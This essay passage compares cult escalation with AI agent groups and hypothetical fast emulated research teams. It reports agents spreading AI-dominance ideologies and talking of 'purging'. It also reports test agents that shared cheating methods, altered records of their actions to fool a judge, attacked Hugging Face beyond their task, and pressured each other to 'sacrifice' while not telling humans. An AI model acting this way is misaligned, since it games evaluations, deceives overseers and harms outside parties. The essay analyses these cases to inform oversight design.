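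chance of A = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is how far they lean towards A by themselves. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent chooses A 69 per cent of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 8 per cent of the time when nine in ten agents back B. The group can then stay with B for a long time even though every member leans towards A.

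With Google's model Gemma 3 27B, a group could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the questions. De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 ordinary ones. On one contested social question, the group adopted the opinion of the 35 and kept it after they were removed, although no agent had any memory of earlier rounds. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after exposure to 225 agents with fixed opinions.

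A norm can therefore outlive those who imposed it, much as the belief in a "transit" outlived the leaders of the Solar Temple. The stubborn agents did not need to persuade anyone or have any special standing. But they made up about two-fifths of the enlarged group, a far larger share than a single leader among many followers. The agents also had only two answers to choose from, so a group could switch answers but could not become more extreme than its most extreme member.

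### Ideas that weaken and conversations that intensify

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a programming project and gave one of them a role closer to a prophet's, with instructions to hold an ideology and spread it. Another model rewrote these instructions over many generations, and the researchers kept the versions that won the most converts. Some ideologies were harmless, such as a love of whales, while others called for AI systems to dominate people.

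The whale ideology spread well. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 turned their project into software for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. The same model resisted the call for AI dominance, but agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash often dropped their work and adopted it. Some then talked of "purging" those who had not converted. In a group whose ideology was Chinese dominance, one agent announced that the network was "now 83% pure". Agents that had started with ordinary instructions also talked this way among themselves, so the hostility did not come only from the first agent. It was mostly talk, with few seriously harmful actions. The original message was also uncompromising, so these groups had less room to escalate than Peoples Temple did.

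The ideas usually became milder as they passed through more agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues set up chains of meetings in which two agents exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the meeting, apart from any files they had saved. After several meetings, a demand for AI rights had become a suggestion that agents treat the next mind they met as real, and a belief in American dominance had become a note about the software the agents ran on. Each agent put the idea in its own words and made it more acceptable. The versions that survived best told each convert to copy the text word for word.

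The first agent did much of the converting itself. When it could reach only one other agent, few of the rest adopted its ideas, so being in touch with everybody helped a founder spread them. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the other agents' instructions made them almost immune.

Two agents can also escalate each other's behaviour without a founder. In May 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state in its report on Claude Opus 4. Researchers had let two copies of the model talk with no task. The copies discussed consciousness, thanked each other more and more warmly, and moved on to spiritual language, emoji and finally near silence. *Claude 4*, a summary of the report, reports that 90 to 100 per cent of open-ended conversations ended this way. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton called it a kind of feedback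 loop.

This resembles escalation, since each reply started from the warmth of the last, but neither copy asked the other to do or give up anything. The direction of the conversations also depended on the model, so the loop amplified whatever tendency training had left in that model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests with 200 conversations per model. Copies of Claude Opus 4 most often discussed consciousness, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 discussed whether they were merely performing, and copies of Claude Mythos Preview discussed uncertainty.

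Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* reports that models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. They still thanked each other and discussed consciousness, but then brought the conversation to a natural close.

### A religion on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. A day later an account announced that the "Church of Molt" was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Its religion, Crustafarianism, compared the way an agent changes to a lobster shedding its shell. The lobsters came from the software most of the agents ran on, which began as a lobster-themed assistant, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* reports that an agent named RenBot took the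 title "The Shellbreaker" and offered a faith for agents "who refuse to die by truncation", meaning the loss of their stored text. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, counted 112 verses of scripture, including one that defined true freedom as "finding a master worthy of trust".

That sounds like charismatic authority, but people may have written much of it. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, and security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind them. The site's flaws also let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to separate autonomous posts from those influenced by people. An agent left to itself wakes on a schedule, such as every four hours, while a person prompts it at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours with a standard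 deviation of one hour, the result is 0.25, which suggests a schedule. Li treated anything below 0.5 as autonomous and anything above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to measure, 15 per cent looked autonomous, 55 per cent looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The account that founded Crustafarianism posted irregularly. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and the religion's share of posts fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent.

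None of this proves that a person wrote the founding post, since irregular timing is only indirect evidence and a fad would have faded anyway. Someone who says they own the founding agent claims that it started the religion while they slept. But an owner can describe a religion to an agent and let it post, and an expert quoted in Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* thought humans were probably heavily involved. There was also a financial incentive, since tokens named after the religion reached a combined value of more than $3 million.

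Even if agents invented all of Crustafarianism, it never took up more than a small part of Moltbook, and there is no sign that its demands grew. The title of prophet gave no agent power over the others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that influence on the site was brief, that no lasting leaders emerged, and that agents barely changed in response to one another. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time. Moltbook was huge and constantly active, but it lacked the lasting relationships that high-demand groups use to pressure their members.

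### The message board

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the next five days for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

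The board began on the evening of 8 July with a request for help. The agent that posted it had a task that couldn't be solved in the intended way, as was the case for perhaps a third of the tasks. Agents that found the board wrote in their private reasoning that they were thrilled ("We've found other agents!"). Within an hour, one posted a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. By 9 July, dozens were working on ways to make cheating look legitimate, including changing the records of their actions. On 11 July, after one of them found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

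This is the clearest case of escalation among AI agents. In under three days, the agents on the board went from asking for help to attacking an outside company, and each stage built on the one before. Their aim throughout was to pass the test, but they became willing to do more to achieve it.

The agents kept going because they had read that a strict judge would check how they obtained each answer, and they concluded that the answers they already had were useless. OpenAI was not using such a judge, so they could have submitted those answers on the first night and passed. But an agent's run ended when it submitted, so it could not tell the others what had happened. The agents on the board therefore kept believing in the judge and spent days trying to deceive it.

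The agents justified joining in only a few words; one acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then noted "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. Of 533 agents who had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, most within hours. Agents who arrived during the attack joined even faster.

The evidence that the board created this attitude is weaker. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent. Many agents found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI's agents had been setting up similar boards during training since May. Seven hundred copies accepting the same excuse are weaker evidence of social pressure than seven hundred people would be. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on another OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts,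 and found that it often sided with the agents uncritically.

Some agents became leaders, but they were more like managers than prophets. The most prominent, whose name began with PHASEONE, had the same task as the agent that started the board and inherited its notes. It also had much more computing time left. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active, and other agents passed parts of the work on. Other coordinators organised the attack on Hugging Face. An AI classifier sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the peak and found that 97 mentioned learning about the scoring, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. No agent seems to have obeyed PHASEONE out of a belief that it had special gifts.

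The group still asked some agents to run experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. PHASEONE appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little time left. When one volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, a recruiter replied that the volunteer had nothing to lose, that the result could save hundreds of others, and "please honor commit". The volunteer noted that its gut was against going ahead, then apparently agreed. Another volunteer, which still had a very large budget, received the message "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW" and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

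These exchanges resemble commitment escalation because earlier promises and losses became reasons to give up more. The agents could also have picked up the language of sacrifice from human stories. They risked a failed test, and the recruiters could only argue with those who refused. The agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments prepared its own version, decided the risk was too high, and withdrew minutes before the experiment was due to run.

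Dissent was rare and mostly private. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but a third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the second agent obeyed. The third agent was apparently the one whose discoveries had made it possible to get into Hugging Face. It still had limits, but they were now far from the original rules.

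A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. One agent that came across a leaked private key called for urgent action, but it posted this on the message board.

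## Which mechanisms a secluded team of fast minds would reproduce

OpenAI's agents turned to attacking Hugging Face in under three days. In three days, people who thought a hundred times faster than usual would experience about ten months.

No fast minds exist. Drugs or genetic changes might one day make living people cleverer, but they are unlikely to make anyone think a hundred times faster, because a nerve cell can fire only a few hundred times a second. Most writers on fast minds therefore discuss whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that copies a particular person's brain so closely that it behaves as that person would. An emulation would think faster on a faster computer, and whoever ran the computer could pause the emulation, copy it or restore it from a saved version.

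In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon gives a reason to have emulated researchers work on their own. If one project were four years ahead of its rivals in a race to build powerful AI, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have four thousand years to design safety measures. At a hundred times, they would have four hundred. Salamon thinks emulations are a better bet than an unfamiliar AI because they would start out with human values.

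The problem also arises with a smaller team, such as ten emulated people who run a hundred times faster than usual, work on one hard question for a calendar year and deal with almost nobody else.

### Would their values stay the same?

Writers on emulation disagree about this, partly because they have different processes in mind. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that if engineers could separate job skills from the rest of the human mind, minds with only those skills might outcompete the others, and much of what people value could disappear.

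The economist Robin Hanson describes a whole economy of emulated minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). He is much less worried about changing values, which he regards as normal because ours already differ from those of our farming ancestors. He also expects emulated minds to become less flexible with age, so employers would eventually retire them and start again from younger copies.

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* that selection would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such unity could increase the risk that they override human values, though copies that keep returning to a saved state might hold the same values for ever. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, treating the paper as an extra argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. He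 had debated that view with Yudkowsky and did not share it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suspected in 2018 that human values fail in unfamiliar situations, much as AI systems often fail on data unlike their training data. Sudden power, new technology or a clever argument might lead decent people to values they would now reject, even if nobody competes with them or means any harm.

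A secluded team of ten has no rivals inside its own world, so Dai's worry applies to it more directly than Bostrom's. Restoring members from saved copies would limit the kind of change Dai fears, but would also give whoever chose the copies great power over the team.

### Two clocks

At a hundred times ordinary speed, short delays outside become long ones for the team.

| In the outside world | For the team |
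|---|---|
| A five-minute phone call | More than eight hours |
| A supervisor's night off, 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 67 days |
| A weekend, Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | Almost nine months |
| A week between messages | 700 days |
| A month-long laboratory experiment | More than eight years |
| A year | A century |

If groups changed at the speed of their members' thinking, the equivalent of Peoples Temple's sixteen months in Guyana would take five calendar days. The six and a half years from Aum's first death to the subway attack would take about 24 days, and the two and a half years from Applewhite's proposal to the Heaven's Gate suicides would take nine days. A supervisor who was away for the weekend could miss the equivalent of more than half of the Temple's time in Guyana.

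Nobody knows whether social change scales with thinking speed in this way. Conversations, confessions and rumours would presumably speed up, but outside events such as elections would not. Aum also needed laboratories and trucks, which work at ordinary speed. The OpenAI agents show that a group's norms can change within hours, though they were programs with a single task. The figures are therefore better read as the shortest plausible times than as forecasts.

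In the equation for a leader who always asks for one step more, the norm stops a/b steps from the outside standard, where a is the leader's pull and b is the pull of outside views. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, it stops at 4 steps. Now suppose that the team thinks 100 times faster than outsiders, that each round is one subjective week, and that outsiders keep writing at their usual calendar rate. Each round then brings a hundredth as much outside opinion, so b falls to 0.0005 and the norm stops at 400 steps. After 200 rounds, or two calendar weeks, it has already moved 38 steps.

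In the model, the danger comes from a fast leader with slow critics. If the leader lived outside and wrote to the team at ordinary speed, a would also fall to a hundredth of its value, and the norm would again stop at 4 steps.

### Nine mechanisms

The verdicts in this table are judgments about a case that nobody has observed, so they rest on comparison with ordinary groups.

| Mechanism | In the secluded team | A possible remedy |
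|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Strengthened | Frequent pauses |
| Lack of outside information | Strengthened, even without censorship | Critics who get time to read and reply |
| Exit cost | Higher or lower, depending on who runs the computers | A guaranteed place outside |
| Selection by departure | Weakened, but copying could replace it | Outsiders keep the saved copies |
| Commitment escalation | Reproduced | A review by members' earlier selves |
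| The leader's role | Strengthened if a leader emerges | Equal speed for everyone |
| Secrecy | Strengthened | Recorded messages and a private way to complain |
| A hostile outside world | Weakened in fact, perhaps strengthened in the team's imagination | Rules for shutdown agreed in advance |
| Bodily exhaustion | Absent unless somebody imposes it | Rest that nobody inside can cancel |

#### Isolation and outside information

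Even with an open internet connection, the team would be isolated. A sentence that takes an ordinary person five seconds to say would last more than eight minutes for a member of the team. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that very fast minds might deal mainly with each other because ordinary people would seem so slow.

Isolation alone is not enough to make a group extreme, since crews spend whole winters at Antarctic research stations without becoming cults. But those crews know when the next plane is due, and a team with no date for going home would be more like a commune.

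The team would be isolated even if nobody censored its news. Giving its members every book ever written would help, because people have already criticised most bad ideas in print, but no book would answer an argument the team had just invented. If members spent a year of their own time talking themselves into something terrible, outsiders would have had less than four days to notice.

The team would need a message every 101 minutes, day and night, to hear from outsiders once per subjective week. Outsiders working in shifts could send these, but they would have little time to read what they were answering. It might be better to run the team for one day in thirty. The team would do a hundred days of work in that day, and outsiders would have the next 29 days to read it while the team was paused. Members would not notice the pause, and they would still do more than three years' work each year.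 Sponsors racing against rivals might refuse, because they would give up most of the speed they had paid for.

A second fast team could criticize the first without delay, but it might drift too. In the equation, if both teams' leaders push in the same direction, the teams stay close to each other but neither pulls the other back. To correct the first team, the second would have to start from different views or report to someone who wanted different things.

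#### Leaving the team

An emulated member can leave only if somebody provides another computer to run on. If the team's leader controls the hardware, leaving would be harder than at Jonestown, where eleven people escaped through the jungle on the morning of the massacre.

Speed would make leaving easier in one way. Someone who quit after ten subjective years would find their friends and family only five weeks older, whereas people who leave an ordinary closed group after ten years may find that their old life has gone. But speed would make short breaks harder. After a week at home, a member would return to colleagues who had lived through almost two years without them, so few would try life outside before deciding whether to quit.

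How much this matters depends on what members have to go back to. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups in the rationalist community, a movement that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knew people in several such groups, said that members of the same group could have very different experiences. A major difference was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Brennan belongs to the community and knew some interviewees personally, which encouraged frankness but may also have affected the account.

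For emulations, security would mean having a computer and an income outside the team that the team could not take away. An outsider could also regularly ask each member in private whether they wanted to leave.

#### Copies instead of departures

A team of ten might be unable to do its work if it lost its four most moderate members, so its sponsors would probably discourage people from leaving. That would weaken selection by departure, in which a group becomes more extreme because its moderates leave. The sponsors might instead replace doubters with copies of someone more devoted.

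If a team has ten members, one preferring each level of severity from 1 to 10, replacing the three mildest with copies of the severest would raise the average from 5.5 to 7.9 without shrinking the team. Repeating this would eventually leave ten copies of one person. Their agreement could look like that of ten independent people, though it would reflect only one person's opinion. Groups of AI agents already have this problem.

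A saved copy could also be used against a doubter. Salamon points out that people could save themselves at a moment of peak productivity and return to that state whenever they felt different. She adds that a "Big Brother" could do the same to keep people's goals fixed. A team could restore a dissenter to the week before the doubts began. In Asch's experiments, an ally who gave in to the majority weakened dissent more than one who left the room. A restored colleague would sincerely agree with the majority and have no memory of having objected.

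No human leader has ever been able to restore or duplicate followers from saved copies. The obvious precaution is for outsiders to keep the copies, so that nobody on the team can do this to anyone without their consent and a public record.

#### Commitment, and a review by earlier selves

Commitment escalation probably carries over to fast minds most directly, because it requires neither a remote location nor a charismatic leader. But it also occurs in peaceful groups, so it could make a team stubborn without making it dangerous. One of Brennan's interviewees, Mike Blume, was depressed and unemployed when he joined a rationalist group house. Belief in its mission got him out of bed, and he learned to program and found a job.

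The size of the team's task could make commitment more dangerous. Brennan's interviewees warned that when people believe they are preventing human extinction, almost any sacrifice can seem justified. After fifty subjective years on one approach, members would also find it very painful to conclude that it had failed.

As a remedy, the team's sponsors could restore a saved copy of each member from the first day, show the copies what the team now proposes to do, and ask whether they would have agreed to it. This tests directly for escalation because the copies still judge by their original standards. Salamon mentions the underlying technique of testing a person repeatedly, starting from the same saved copy each time.

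The reviewers would have to work alone and write down their verdict before meeting the team. Brennan observes that an easy way to make someone believe nonsense is to introduce them to four people who believe it and keep critics away. The reviewers might also reject real discoveries, since the results of a hundred years of good research would look strange to anyone from the day it began. They could therefore have a veto over what the team does to other people but not over its theories. Creating a person just to answer a question, and then switching them off, would also trouble many people. Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule out such methods.

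#### Leaders with more time to think

A research team may have no charismatic leader, but this protects it less than it might seem. Brennan reports that people who had been at Leverage Research, a rationalist-linked organisation that studied psychology, blamed no single wrongdoer. Some of its small research groups stayed fairly normal. In others, members questioned each other's motives for hours at a time, and a trainer who had broken someone down might have panic attacks from her own sessions. Researchers there first used "demons" as a metaphor for ideas that pass between minds, but many came to take them more literally.

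A leader who did emerge among emulations would have new advantages. If the leader ran at a thousand times ordinary speed and everyone else at a hundred, the leader would have ten minutes to prepare an answer for every minute a colleague spent thinking. Copies of the leader could also sit with every member at once. On the other hand, an emulated leader would not age or fall ill, and illness was among the pressures that Walliss found in almost every violent group he examined. Most of the leader's advantages would disappear if everyone ran at the same speed and nobody inside controlled the computers.

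#### Secrecy

A team working on a dangerous technology would easily become secretive, because it has good reasons to hide its results from the public. Leverage's research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the healthier groups could not see the problems in the troubled ones, and the troubled ones came to suspect sabotage.

Secrecy can also hide how many people object. Brennan describes Black Lotus, a group that camped at Burning Man. When a follower complained about the leader, the leader would ask several others for their views. If three said he was wrong and one took his side, he sent his supporter to talk to the person who had complained.

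A computer could record everything an emulated team said to each other, which no police force could do at Jonestown, but somebody would have to read the record. If each member produced ten thousand words a day, the team would produce ten million words per calendar day, enough to occupy more than eighty full-time readers. AI readers could keep up, though the one that METR used on the OpenAI transcripts often sided with the agents in them. Reading random samples would help, and so would a private channel through which any member could ask for an investigation.

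#### Enemies outside

Real opponents would be less of a problem for a fast team than they were for Jones. The Concerned Relatives campaigned against him for more than a year, which the team would experience as more than a century.

Imagined opponents could be a bigger problem. If supervisors fail to answer over a weekend, the team waits almost nine months and may conclude that the supervisors are angry or have abandoned it. The team would also have a real reason for fear, since outsiders could switch it off without warning. An emulated leader could exploit that fear without inventing a threat, as Jones did when he claimed that soldiers were about to attack. Sponsors could reduce the fear by agreeing beforehand when they would stop the project and promising to keep every member's saved copy safe.

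#### Tiredness

Emulations would not face the farm labor and food shortages that residents of Jonestown did, and sponsors could start each day with well-rested copies. But an emulated brain might still need sleep, and anyone who controlled the software could keep it from sleeping. Removing exhaustion would make the team healthier but would not rule out the worst outcomes, since members of Heaven's Gate were well enough to hold skilled jobs in the years before their mass suicide.

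### Does intelligence protect?

Sponsors would presumably pick very able people, but Aum's scientists are a reason to doubt that such people would notice if their group was going wrong. Psychologists have tested this question more directly.

In 2007, Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave more than 1,400 university students disputed factual claims that touched on their sex, religion, and whether they smoked or drank. Students tended to judge the claims in ways that suited their own situation, and those with higher cognitive ability did so about as much as the others. In a later experiment, American students read about a car that was unusually deadly to people in other cars. They were more willing to ban a German model from American roads than to let Germany ban an American one, and the more able students were again no fairer than the rest.

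Dan Kahan and colleagues claimed that ability can make such bias worse. They showed 1,111 Americans a table of numbers that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same numbers were about gun control, those people did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the two political camps ended up further apart. In 2023, however, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. It is therefore doubtful that intelligence makes people more biased, or that it makes them fair.

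Ability helps with simpler errors. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2019 that people who reasoned more carefully were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suited their politics. A clever team would probably catch a faked miracle or an arithmetic error. It would be less reliable at judging evidence that its own project was a mistake, which matters most here. Stanovich and West deliberately gave their students no reminder to be impartial, so a team with a firm procedure for arguing the other side might do better than those students did.

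### The Zizians

Police and prosecutors link six deaths since 2022 to a small group that outsiders call Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, its alleged leader. Members do not use the name or accept that they have a leader. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

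Two of the dead belonged to the group. One died in 2022 during an alleged attack on Curtis Lind, a California landlord, and the other died in a shoot-out in Vermont in January 2025 that also killed a border agent, David Maland. Lind was killed a few days before the shoot-out. The remaining two were a member's parents, who died in Pennsylvania in December 2022.

The courts have yet to decide most of what the group did. WHYY reported early in 2026 that seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial. The defendant in the Vermont case had pleaded not guilty to murder, and a lawyer for one of those accused of attacking Lind said his client was not guilty. Scolforo and Whittle (2026) report in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* that one member left jail on bail that February. Ramer reports in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group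 is charged* that prosecutors charged another member in June with killing her parents; she had earlier denied any role. Courthouse News noted in 2025 that LaSota faced no charges over any of the killings. She does face a federal gun charge and will represent herself, according to Fenton (2026) in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

Brennan blames the violence in this case on an unusual version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) that taught people always to escalate when threatened. Many scholars instead treat a violent group's beliefs as excuses for what isolation or a leader made people do. Always escalating is appealing because nobody gains by threatening a person who is known never to back down. But it works badly against police officers, who don't know the theory and won't back down either.

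According to Brennan, members argued for this rule for years before any violence. The man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If so, an idea spread without a commune or a leader giving orders, as the belief in a "transit" did among the last members of the Solar Temple. But Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative. More practical motives could also explain the violence. Prosecutors allege that the first attack on Lind came when members faced eviction, and by the time of his death he was the main witness against them. As in Aum, a doctrine may have made violence acceptable while ordinary disputes determined who was attacked.

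The case does not show that clever people are more prone to violence. Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen very strange groups in the rationalist community, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just more interesting to read about. Many members of the troubled groups were also poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families.

Brennan's more useful point is that people who ignore convention and act on whatever conclusion an argument leads to, two habits that rationalists admire, need to be right more often than people who follow custom. If an argument has twenty independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all of them hold is only 36 per cent. A fast team could build much longer arguments in an afternoon, without anyone outside checking any of the steps.

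### Reasons to expect a safer team

A team of fast minds could be screened more carefully than a commune. Peoples Temple took almost everyone, whereas the team's sponsors could interview candidates for months, talk to people who had disagreed with the candidates, and turn away anyone who was looking for a saviour. But the sponsors could choose only among volunteers, and people willing to leave everyone they know for a subjective century may be unusually devoted to begin with.

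Fast minds would both make and find their mistakes sooner in calendar time, so their speed gives no protection unless something speeds up correction more than error. The nature of the task could do that. Brennan found that rationalist groups worked better when they could tell from results in the outside world whether they had succeeded. At Leverage, the team developing a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams whose members analysed each other's minds. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help.

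A fast team working on a mathematical proof could check each step by computer, although the computer would seem a hundred times slower to them than it does to us. A team that needed laboratory results would wait eight subjective years for a month-long experiment, and its members could spend much of that time analysing each other. A team deciding what the future should value could not check its conclusions by experiment. It would have the greatest need for outside critics, but its members could also most easily persuade themselves that those critics had not thought about the question for long enough.

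Written records would let members compare a new demand with what they promised at the start, but records did not stop Heaven's Gate from redefining suicide. They would be more useful if outsiders kept the original and decided what it meant. Brennan suggests that rationalists adopt "ethical injunctions" against acts, such as murder, that a person should not commit even when there seems to be a very good argument for them. A team could agree on a short list of injunctions before it started and give outsiders the power to stop the computers if the team broke one.

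Sponsors could also appoint at least two members to argue against the majority, since having even one ally makes dissent easier and a lone official critic is easy to ignore. These critics would need protection from being replaced or restored to an earlier state, and someone outside the team would have to listen to them.

The nearest historical parallel to such a team may be Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. It was remote, the army censored the mail, and its members believed the war might depend on them. They also had their families with them, a government to answer to and a device that would either work or fail, and the laboratory did not turn into a cult. But many of the scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that it would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat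 left, and hardly anyone else did. Richard Feynman, who stayed, later reproached himself for not reconsidering the work after Germany's defeat, when his original reason for doing it was gone.
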